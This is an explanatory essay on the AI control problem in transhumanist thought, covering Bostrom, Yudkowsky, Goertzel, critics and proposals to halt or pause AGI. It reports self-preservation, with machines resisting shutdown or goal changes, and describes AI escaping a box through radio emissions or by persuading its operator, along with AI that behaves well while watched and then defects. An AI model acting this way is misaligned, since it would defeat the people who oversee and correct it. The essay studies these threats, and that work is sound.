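# The AI control problem in transhumanist thought: solve it, or halt AGI development?

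## What is the control problem, and what is transhumanism?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to extend their lives and abilities far beyond present human limits. The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human one, does what its makers intend. Transhumanists were among the first to work on it because they saw such machines as both the quickest way to achieve their goals and a possible end to everything. Many transhumanists have argued that somebody will build these machines sooner or later, so the effort should go into making them safe. Others, including some who started that effort, now think it is safer not to build them, or at least not yet.

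### What transhumanists want

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ* for the World Transhumanist Association, defined transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. Its members believe it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally, especially through technologies that would end ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. They also study the potential benefits and dangers of those technologies, so concern about catastrophe was part of transhumanism from early on.

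Transhumanists use "posthuman" for a being whose basic capacities exceed those of present people so radically that it no longer clearly counts as human. Bostrom describes transhumanists who want intellects as far above any living genius as humans are above other primates, bodies that resist disease and do not age, and control over their own moods. Someone might become posthuman through many small improvements to a biological body, or by uploading, which means scanning a brain and running the same processes on a computer. Some posthumans might be artificial minds from the start. Transhumanists want becoming posthuman to be optional, and Bostrom adds that a world with posthumans could still include humans.

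Most of what transhumanists want requires tools that nobody has yet. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligent machine, better at research than any scientist, would quickly develop almost any technology that people can now foresee. His list includes the end of ageing and disease, uploading, and the revival of cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of later repair). An early essay, *What is Transhumanism?*, puts superintelligent machines first in its list of coming possibilities and describes outcomes ranging from unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life.

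An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Transhumanists consider such a loss especially large because that potential includes everything posthumans might have become. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) set out the movement's aims, and others later revised it. The version that the association Humanity+ adopted in 2009 lists both reducing existential risks and preserving life and health as urgent priorities.

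### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence goes well beyond that. In *FAQ*, a post to the email list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect far better than even the most gifted people at nearly everything, including sound judgement and dealing with others. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Bostrom also excludes corporations and the scientific community, because he considers them too loosely integrated to count as one intellect and worse than a single person at many things; the scientific community, for example, can't hold a real-time conversation.

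People often conflate AGI and superintelligence in debate because one might quickly lead to the other. In 2003 Bostrom thought that getting from existing computers to human-level AI would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and said the second step might take days. A human-level machine could improve its own source code and design better hardware for itself. Copying it would cost almost nothing beyond the computers to run it on, so one artificial researcher could soon become a great many. This process, in which AI does the research behind more capable AI, which then does that research faster, is called recursive self-improvement. If it works as Bostrom supposed, a decision to build AGI is in practice a decision to build superintelligence. If the second step turns out to be slow, people would have time to study AGI before anything stronger arrived. How alarming AGI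 itself looks therefore depends a good deal on how soon one expects superintelligence to follow.

### Paperclips, or danger without malice

Bostrom's best-known example of why a very intelligent machine could be dangerous is deliberately silly. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its top goal turns out to be manufacturing paperclips. Without any ill will toward anyone, it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

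The paperclip example rests on two claims, and Bostrom (2012) argues for both in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a system can use that skill to make paperclips as well as to pursue any other goal. Bostrom argues that this could hold even if there are moral truths and anybody who fully grasps them will act on them, because a machine could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. A highly intelligent machine therefore might not see that paperclips are not worth a planet. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and leaves open which goals engineers would find easy or hard to instil.

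The other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so very different agents, including the paperclip maker, will tend to pursue them.

- A machine that someone has switched off makes no paperclips, so it has a reason to stay running, even if it places no value on its own existence.
- If its programmers gave it a different goal, there would be fewer paperclips. Judged by the goal it has now, the change is a loss, and it has a reason to prevent it. Bostrom thinks this reason runs deeper than survival, because a copy with the same goal would do just as well.
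- Matter, energy and computing power all help. Even a goal as modest as making exactly 32 paperclips can lead to endless acquisition, since the machine could always use further resources to check once more that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking costs it nothing and there is nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

In this argument, people are both a potential threat to the machine, because they may interfere, and a source of raw material. It also follows that good behavior under observation proves little, since a machine that cooperates because doing so serves its goals will stop once it expects to achieve more by not cooperating.

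Bostrom qualifies this argument in several ways. An agent might change its own goals on purpose, for instance so that others can trust its promises. One that faces rivals of similar power may decide that expansion isn't worthwhile. And even if we know that a superintelligence will want resources, we can't infer how it will get them. The larger doubt is whether real AI systems will have a single, definite top goal. He concedes that people mostly do not, and in 2003 he recommended building superintelligence with an explicit goal, arguing that such a machine would keep its goal and so, if the goal were friendly, would stay friendly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI, a self-improving AI with good goals that it keeps, rests on the same reasoning. Current systems get their tendencies from training on large amounts of data and feedback, and nobody writes a top goal into them, so how far the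 argument applies to them is an empirical question.

### The control problem

Bostrom named the control problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the legal philosopher John Danaher explains it through a familiar problem in economics. A buyer who hires an agent to find a house cannot easily tell how hard the agent looked, and the agent, who won't live there, mainly wants the fee. An AI project has this problem twice. The sponsors must get the engineers to do what the sponsors want, which is an ordinary management problem. The engineers must then get the AI to do what the engineers want, which is the control problem. They have to solve it in advance, since a finished superintelligence might be impossible for anyone to correct. Strictly speaking, they have to get its precursor right, as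 Danaher notes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014).

Bostrom sorts the possible methods into two families. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Motivation selection shapes what it wants to do.

The simplest form of capability control is boxing. The developers keep the machine in a sealed room with no robot arms and no network connection, and perhaps let it answer questions only with "yes" or "no" over a text terminal. A computer can still give off radio waves by moving electrons around inside its processor, so the room should be a Faraday cage, which blocks them. Danaher asks how many readers had thought of that before he mentioned it. The designers of a box have to anticipate every way out, and the machine is better than they are at finding them. It might also talk the person at the terminal into letting it out.

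Bostrom still thinks boxes are useful as a temporary measure. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to a later chapter, says he sees capability control as a short-term measure and expects that people will at some point want to select the AI's motives. Part of the reason is that a box tight enough to be safe keeps the AI from doing much of what its makers wanted it for, and they may lose patience and loosen it. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, adds that boxing one AI does not stop the next developer from building another without a box. On this view, capability control is like slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a solution but does not solve the problem. The guide then allows that this may be too pessimistic, since a contained AI might do enough useful work to make the world more stable.

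Some readers of the book thought the worry was overdone. The science writer Brian Clegg asked why people could not simply unplug an AI, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer, expected engineers to go on reprogramming AI whenever they disliked its decisions, and found it hard to imagine how a machine would lock them out. Both accurately describe AI as it was in 2014. But according to the instrumental convergence argument, a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and neither Clegg nor Kelly explains why it would be unable to do so.

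Motivation selection aims to give a machine the same goals as its makers, so that it doesn't need to be contained. The most direct version is to write down the right values and code them in. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the famous example, but a discouraging one, because most of his plots are about how the laws go wrong. *Superintelligence 14*, the reading group's notes on these methods, asks whether a thousand researchers could specify human values in a decade, given that the failures so far come from a few people thinking for a short time. Bostrom also describes an indirect version, in which the makers specify a procedure for working out what people value and leave the hard intellectual work to the AI.

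Timing is a further difficulty. A system too simple to be dangerous may also be too simple to represent anything like human welfare, while one clever enough to represent it may resist having its goals changed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had greatly exaggerated this problem. He argued that a machine capable of manipulating people would need to understand their morals well, and he could not see why it would then be hard to make it comply with them. He proposed choosing a list of admirable dead people and instructing the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Language models now discuss human morals fluently, which supports his claim about understanding. But by the orthogonality thesis, a system can know what people would disapprove of and give it no weight, and most of the research that followed has tried to get systems to act on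 that knowledge.

That research is called alignment, and it aims to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Economists already spoke of aligning managers' interests with those of shareholders, for example by paying managers in stock, and from about 2014 researchers such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke of "value alignment" for machines. The shorter term "alignment" caught on, and few people now say "motivation selection". In much technical writing, "control" has narrowed to something close to Bostrom's capability control. This report uses "the control problem" in its original, wider sense, with alignment as the half that concerns the system's goals.

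### Four ways of not building it

The alternative to controlling a superintelligence is to hold back from making one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "capability restraint", a useful umbrella term, but one that covers very different policies.

| | What stops | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Research on the technology itself | For good | Nothing; the point is to give it up |
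| Halt | Development of more capable AI, under enforcement | Open-ended | Stated conditions, such as proof of safety, or nothing specified |
| Pause | The same development as in a halt | A limited time | The end of the period |
| Pacing | Nothing; AI capabilities grow more slowly | As long as safety work lags behind | Safety work catching up |

"Relinquishment" is the computer scientist Bill Joy's term, and "pacing" covers a group of proposals from 2026. The differences matter especially to transhumanists. Relinquishing superintelligence means permanently giving up the benefits that only it could provide. A pause delays those benefits, so people who die in the meantime miss them, and pacing may delay them by less. An objection that is decisive against relinquishment can therefore be quite weak against a pause. Conversely, a pause of a few months is much less likely than a permanent ban to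 be long enough, though it is easier to imagine governments agreeing to it.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI often confuse three questions: whether anyone can make AGI safe, whether anyone can stop its development, and which of the two is better to attempt. Alignment and a halt could both fail, so showing that one is impossible does not show that the other is feasible.

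The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025) by distinguishing several ways to escape disaster. People *avoid* the problem if they build no superintelligent agents, as has been the case so far. They *handle* it if they build such agents without losing control of them, but can safely use them only for certain tasks or under tight restrictions. They *solve* it if they keep control and can also safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities. Carlsmith calls safety without the benefits "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary. Even solving the problem, in his sense, does not guarantee lasting safety or ensure that a careful developer can keep up with a reckless one, so another laboratory could still cause a disaster.

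The choice of which course to attempt depends on how much damage a failed attempt would do, as well as on which is likelier to work. The first two questions don't cover that damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that alignment work has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding in time and a campaign for a halt has a 10 per cent chance. If a failed campaign does no harm, people can try for the halt and fall back on alignment, which raises the chance of escaping disaster to 37 per cent (10 per cent, plus 30 per cent of the remaining 90). If the failed campaign provokes a backlash or wastes time, so that alignment's chance drops to 20 per cent, the total is 28 per cent, and it would have been better to pursue alignment alone. This calculation also counts only survival. It treats a world that never builds superintelligence as just as good as one that builds it safely, and few transhumanists would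 agree with that.

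## Why did transhumanists make controlling superintelligence their goal?

The first transhumanists to organise around superintelligence wanted to build it as fast as possible and did not expect to need to control it. They took up the control problem when they stopped believing that a very intelligent machine would automatically be good. They still wanted what such a machine could do and still thought somebody would build it, so they tried to work out how to give it good goals.

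### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

The underlying idea is older than the movement. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the passage but omits this condition, which comes at the end of Good's sentence.

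The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the singularity. Transhumanists could already discuss it in *Extropy* magazine, which Max More and Tom Morrow had launched in 1988, and through the Extropy Institute, which they had launched in 1992. The institute's email list introduced many people to transhumanism in the mid-1990s. The Extropians' principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and, at first, "spontaneous order", a libertarian term for order that arises without anyone directing it. Bostrom reports that some transhumanists doubted there would be a singularity and thought AI would probably never bring any very sudden change.

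Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on these lists, thought that people should make the singularity happen. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. It was not enough to expect it or to want it only for oneself. One of his reasons for wanting the singularity was that about 150,000 people die every day. He hoped a superintelligence could end this while his four grandparents were still alive. He also feared a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience.

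On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a schedule on the Extropians' list. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. These dates were his estimate of how long people had before nanotechnology could destroy humanity, not of when a seed AI was most likely to be built. The plan relied on volunteers writing open-source code, a new industry selling AI that helped programmers, and a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" to pay for the core work.

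Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins that July. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI (2024) says that the founders meant to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. While looking into how to make such an AI friendly, Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment.

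The change was gradual. In the April 2001 revision of his principles, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He still thought this probable, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to people. The institute was founded to cause an intelligence explosion, but by 2010 it was trying to make one survivable. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. The institute has since gone further and called for a halt to AGI development.

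### Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the first long treatment of the new problem. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it can make plans in the real world, however capable it later becomes. This rules out methods that work only while the AI is fairly stupid or believes something false, because they will fail as the AI improves. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

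"Control" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what he had in mind. He criticised most existing proposals, including unbreakable laws in the style of Asimov, for assuming that the machine wants to rebel and trying to restrain it. He called this the adversarial attitude. He thought people dominate and resent because they evolved to, and that an AI would have such motives only if its makers put them there. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He wanted an AI that understood why its programmers had given it a goal and would correct their mistakes in stating it. Ideally, it would do the friendly thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was.

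Yudkowsky expected a friendly superintelligence to become extremely powerful. In his "Sysop Scenario", it would act as something like an operating system for the whole Solar System, leaving people free to do as they liked except harm one another. He objected to an alternative that a libertarian might prefer, in which many independent superintelligences each run their own community. If superintelligences kept being created, he argued, one would sooner or later be an aggressor and destroy everyone who lacked perfect defences. He added that the AI would have to judge this for itself, and that its programmers should not build his preference in.

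He expected the work to be strikingly easy by today's lights. He predicted that a project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one. He also thought that waiting would make things worse, because faster computers would lower the skill needed to build an AI, until any good hacker might manage it, but not the skill needed to make one friendly. He concluded that friendly AI should come soon after AI first becomes possible. If friendliness takes much longer than he supposed, the same reasoning leads to a different conclusion, because the careless team then has a large lead.

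By 2008, Yudkowsky was stressing how little anyone knew about AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter written for academics in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he warned that the greatest danger was people believing too early that they understood AI. He distinguished philosophical failure, in which developers build what they intended but their goal was a bad one, from technical failure, in which the machine does something they never intended. He illustrated technical failure with a story, quite possibly apocryphal, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on their photographs but failed in use. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the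 weather instead of detecting tanks.

### Bostrom's argument for building it soon

Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI contains the shortest complete version of the transhumanist case. The steps are these:

1. The first superintelligence would be very powerful, and quite possibly unrivalled. It could bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it.
2. What happens to everyone would then depend on its top goal, so its makers should make that goal friendliness.
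3. A superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal will not deliberately give it up.
4. It could reduce or remove other existential risks, above all the risk of people using advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism.
5. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to take the gamble at some point.
6. The overall risk is therefore lowest if people build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

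The argument for making control the goal depends largely on the claim that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. *The Transhumanist FAQ* gave a similar answer to people who wanted bans. The claim and the rest of the argument both need testing.

The first superintelligence would be unrivalled only if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence were fast. If it takes only days, as Bostrom supposed, the leading project will finish before anyone else can catch up. If it takes several years, rivals could copy the project's methods or steal its code, and no single machine's goal would determine the outcome. The friendliness of every powerful system would then matter, as would the relations between them. Even an unrivalled superintelligence that does exactly what its makers want could be dangerous to everyone else. Bostrom warned that the makers might give it the goal of serving only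 themselves or whoever had paid for it, and no one could stop it from carrying out that goal.

### Would a friendly goal preserve itself?

Bostrom calls the argument for goal stability elementary. A friendly machine would keep its goal for the same reason the paperclip maker would keep its own, which is that a change would be a loss by the standard of its current goal. Similarly, a friend who cares about you would refuse a pill that made him want to hurt you.

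This argument is sound, but it shows only that a machine would try to keep its goals, and the machine could still fail by mistake. To keep its goals while rewriting itself, it has to design a successor that shares them, which is the same control problem its programmers faced. This explains how Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist who helped popularise the term AGI, could list among the core beliefs of Yudkowsky and Bostrom that an AI free to modify itself would probably end up with different goals.

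A machine with a slightly wrong goal has the same reason to keep it as a machine with the right one. The argument from goal stability is therefore reassuring only to people who are confident that they specified the goal correctly before the machine could resist changes to it.

The argument also applies only to a machine with one explicit top goal, which is why Bostrom recommended building it that way. In 2003 it was natural to imagine AI as a program with a goal written into it.

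Developers did not build today's leading systems like that. A neural network consists of many adjustable numbers, and training repeatedly nudges them so that the network's outputs on examples or tasks score better. No line in the result contains the goal, so developers have to infer what the system is aiming at, if it has a single aim, from its behaviour and from partial methods for looking inside. Bostrom's argument covers a mind that decides whether to edit itself, but a network does not choose the changes that training makes to it.

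So the argument doesn't show that a trained system which behaves well will continue to do so. It still implies that if a network picks up a lasting goal partway through training, and understands that further training may change that goal, it has the motive Bostrom described, whether or not its developers wanted that goal. The tank story better illustrates the other difficulty, which is that training rewards whatever produces good scores, and several quite different goals may do so equally well.

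### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

This nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1986, would consist of machines that assemble objects atom by atom and could quickly produce vast arsenals. Bostrom argued that it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive first, because if people survived that risk, superintelligence could then protect them from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology arrived first, they would have to survive its risk and then face the risk from superintelligence as well.

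Yudkowsky had given much the same argument in 2001. He argued that AI was the best problem to tackle first, because a well-designed AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than well-managed nanotechnology would do to make AI safe. He thought people were bad at such comparisons because they try to escape any existential risk they notice. Rather than accept a certain 20 per cent risk, they might choose a supposed 5 per cent chance of no risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk, which amounts to a total risk of 85.5 per cent.

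The arithmetic is right, but the argument from order is based on the assumption that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. People might instead be able to use extra time to make it safer. In an invented example, superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction if people build it soon and a 10 per cent risk if they take some decades longer, while nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk in the meantime. Waiting then carries a total risk of 14.5 per cent (the chance of surviving both is 0.95 times 0.90, or 85.5 per cent), compared with 30 per cent for building soon. With the other figures unchanged, building soon is safer only if the risk from nanotechnology is above about 22 per cent. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" are therefore in tension, and the right balance depends on how fast care reduces the danger. Bostrom returned to the question of timing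 in a 2026 paper.

Delaying AI could help a great deal if research on friendliness continued in the meantime. Yudkowsky thought waiting would not help, because faster computers don't make friendliness any easier, but a delay would also give researchers more time. It would not bring this benefit if it also stopped research on friendliness, which he feared a hostile public campaign would do.

The threat that made the order urgent has also failed to appear. In 2005 Bostrom noted that little of the money then going into nanotechnology had anything to do with Drexler's assemblers, and that the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley had called them impossible. Yudkowsky's deadline of 2010 passed, and by late 2026 nobody had built an assembler. The general argument can still hold, because other technologies, usually engineered diseases, could take nanotechnology's place. But it then requires an estimate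 of that risk, and it assumes that developing superintelligence won't increase the risk first. Less capable AI may help people develop dangerous technologies before any AI can protect against them.

### Merging with the machines, or giving way to them

Many transhumanists never thought of AI as a separate being that had to be controlled. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) reached far more readers than anything by Yudkowsky, expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He thinks people will merge with their machines through tiny devices that connect the brain to computers, until most of a person's thinking is nonbiological. In his view, such an AI would share human values because it would be part of us.

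If humans merge with AI, the two are never separate sides, so neither has to control the other. Merger also appeals to transhumanists because it preserves the people they want to enhance. But AI may become superintelligent well before brains can keep up, because an AI that runs in a data centre needs no surgery, clinical trials or interface with living tissue. Connecting a brain to a more capable system with the wrong goals would not correct those goals, either. Merger might work as a way to live with AI that is already reasonably safe, but Kurzweil's account does not explain how to make AI safe first.

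The roboticist Hans Moravec took a different view in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He described future machines as humanity's descendants, and thought people should give them every advantage and retire when they had nothing more to contribute. People who accept or welcome replacement by AI are now often called successionists. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), said in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that people should prepare for succession and not resist it.

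Yudkowsky himself was once close to this position. He wrote in 2000 that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He called this outcome the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought it much less attractive than one in which people survived.

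The successionist case is weakest in its claim that AI would replace humanity with "something better". Parents can usually count on their children to love, to be curious and to enjoy things. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nothing guarantees this of an artificial descendant, which might fill the galaxy with paperclips and feel nothing. Successionists who would regret that outcome have to influence what the successor values, so they still face a version of the control problem, though theirs does not require people to survive. Only those who think that whatever wins deserves to win avoid the problem. Successionism also faces a moral objection, since most people have not agreed to be replaced.

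### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel had been trying to build AGI for years and took the singularity as seriously as Yudkowsky did. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book, he agreed that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it and that nobody can predict how they will develop. But he disagreed with the conclusion that they would probably wipe people out.

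Goertzel's main complaint was that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that something is possible and then talk as if it were likely. He wrote that any level of intelligence may in principle go with any goal, but that the atoms of your head could also in principle rearrange themselves into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao. Yudkowsky's circle often argued that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel replied that people will design the first AGIs, teach them and work alongside them, rather than draw them at random, and that later AGIs will grow out of that work.

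This is a good reply to the argument about random minds, and trained language models lend it some support, since they absorb a lot of human morality from an enormous amount of human writing. It mostly doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which concerns what a capable agent with almost any goal would find useful. Goertzel answered that argument separately. He argued that an AI that insists on passing its goals to its successors has fewer designs to choose from than an AI that will build anything powerful, so it would tend to lose to the second kind. He may be right, but a world run by whichever systems cared least about keeping their goals does not sound any safer for people. His argument also weakens Bostrom's hope that a friendly AI will stay friendly as much as it weakens Bostrom's fear of instrumental convergence.

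Ben Goertzel thought other technologies were more dangerous than Bostrom allowed. To deal with that danger, he proposed an "AGI Nanny", a moderately superhuman AI that would watch over people and keep them from destroying themselves while more advanced minds developed slowly. He admitted that this would be a kind of police state, though he hoped a compassionate one. The Nanny would also have to be trustworthy, and its makers could not ensure that without solving much of the control problem.

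In his review, Goertzel objected to what he called "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small, exceptionally rational group can safely build a superintelligence. Bostrom had described an international project whose scientists might have to be physically isolated from the rest of the world. Goertzel preferred open-source development, as in his own OpenCog project. This approach would draw on many people's judgement and probably produce several AGIs that had to coordinate. He conceded that anyone with bad aims could copy the code. He also quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called restricting AGI to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control them.

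People much more worried than Goertzel have made similar criticisms. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a discussion of the institute's early strategy, Wei Dai (2025) argued that a small team working fast and in secret could not rely on its own checks to catch mistakes. Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, pointed out that experts have published security proofs for widely used systems, let the whole field look for flaws, and still found years later that an assumption was wrong. Dai thinks it was lucky that the institute's ideas for building a Friendly AI were nowhere near working, because the institute might otherwise have destroyed the world.

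### Is the problem a product of the ideology?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have made the best-known criticism from outside. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) groups together transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a belief in spreading intelligence through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the very far future is a key moral priority), whose initials form the acronym. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and a vision of the future, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. On their account, both the project of building AGI and the fear of it belong to the bundle, since those who promise paradise and those who predict extinction both treat a godlike machine as the thing that matters. Meanwhile, they argue, companies exploit workers, take people's data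 and concentrate power in the name of building AGI safely.

A fair amount of this history is accurate. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was a prominent eugenicist. People who warned about superintelligence also helped start the race to build it, whatever they intended. According to the discussion with Dai, Shane Legg encountered the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders, including Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel. By Goertzel's account, Bostrom's book helped persuade Elon Musk to give $10 million for research on beneficial AI, and the two largest shares went to Bostrom's institute and Yudkowsky's.

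The link to eugenics is weaker evidence about what transhumanists believe today. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom describes the forced sterilisations in the United States and the murders in Germany, and he presents transhumanism as a defence of individual choice against centrally imposed plans for a better world. A critic can reasonably answer that talk of "posthumans" with far greater capacities still ranks people by ability. But the idea's origins and associations cannot settle whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

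Transhumanists were not the first to worry about controlling machines. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we use a machine we can't effectively interfere with, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. I. J. Good also raised the problem of control in 1965. Their concern did not depend on hopes of uploading or immortality.

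Many people who share the concern today don't rely on transhumanism either. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI considers the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, pivotal in changing opinion that year. Gebru and Torres could point out that company heads benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful, and a list of signatures is weak evidence that the danger is real. The list is still good evidence that people can believe in the danger without being transhumanists.

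Gebru and Torres also make a technical argument. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, but a system meant to do anything at all has no such purpose to test against, so nobody can show that it is safe. They recommend building AI for well-defined tasks instead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would agree that testing can't show that a superintelligence is safe, but they disagree with Gebru and Torres about what to do next. It may seem obvious to someone who doesn't want a posthuman future that nobody should build such a machine, but the transhumanists wanted what it could give them, and most of them also believed that nobody could prevent it from being built.

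## Is AGI inevitable?

In April 2000 Bill Joy challenged the transhumanists' belief that somebody was bound to build superintelligent machines. He thought people could still choose not to. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems and written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so it was hard to dismiss him as a man who feared machines.

### Relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy's unease began in 1998, when he heard Kurzweil say in a hotel bar that people would become robots or fuse with them. In *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired*, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because engineered organisms and self-copying machines can multiply, while a bomb goes off only once. He also expected these technologies to require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials, so a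 small group might do as much damage as a state. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

Joy considered building defences first but decided that they would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. He instead proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He admitted that compliance would be difficult to check, especially where forbidden work was hard to tell from legitimate work. Companies would have to open their laboratories and computers to inspectors, and scientists would have to report colleagues who broke the rules. His main evidence that this could work was that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally.

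Max More answered for the Extropy Institute the next month, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them cures and weapons, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though these are relatively easy to detect. If only some people held back, they would be the responsible ones, and the hateful would stay armed. He concluded that people could not prevent the rise of artificial intelligence and should absorb it into themselves as fast as possible.

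More's ethical objection to relinquishment was mainly that people would go on dying of disease and old age in the meantime. He also wrote that he might reject it even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued knowledge and growth above mere survival. Evidence about whether a ban would work could not settle that disagreement.

Kurzweil agreed with Joy more than people often suppose. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he recalled defending Joy's fears against critics who thought the technologies impossible, but he objected that Joy's remedy was too broad. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology because it resulted from an industry-wide trend towards smaller parts, and many groups were working on it for different reasons. Banning a whole field, he added, would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and others with few scruples.

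Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning giving up particular dangerous designs. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" would make each machine get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so it could not multiply if it escaped.

These rules are attractive because they single out one feature, self-replication, that a useful machine can do without. Such a feature is harder to find in AI, because customers pay for the same general ability to learn and plan that makes a system dangerous. The transhumanist David Wood raises this difficulty in Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* He can imagine the whole world agreeing not to create AGI if someone made a compelling enough argument. But no one knows which improvement to an existing system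 might turn it into AGI, and he thinks it very unlikely that people would halt every project that might produce it. He prefers a rule that developers put as much effort into safety as into capabilities.

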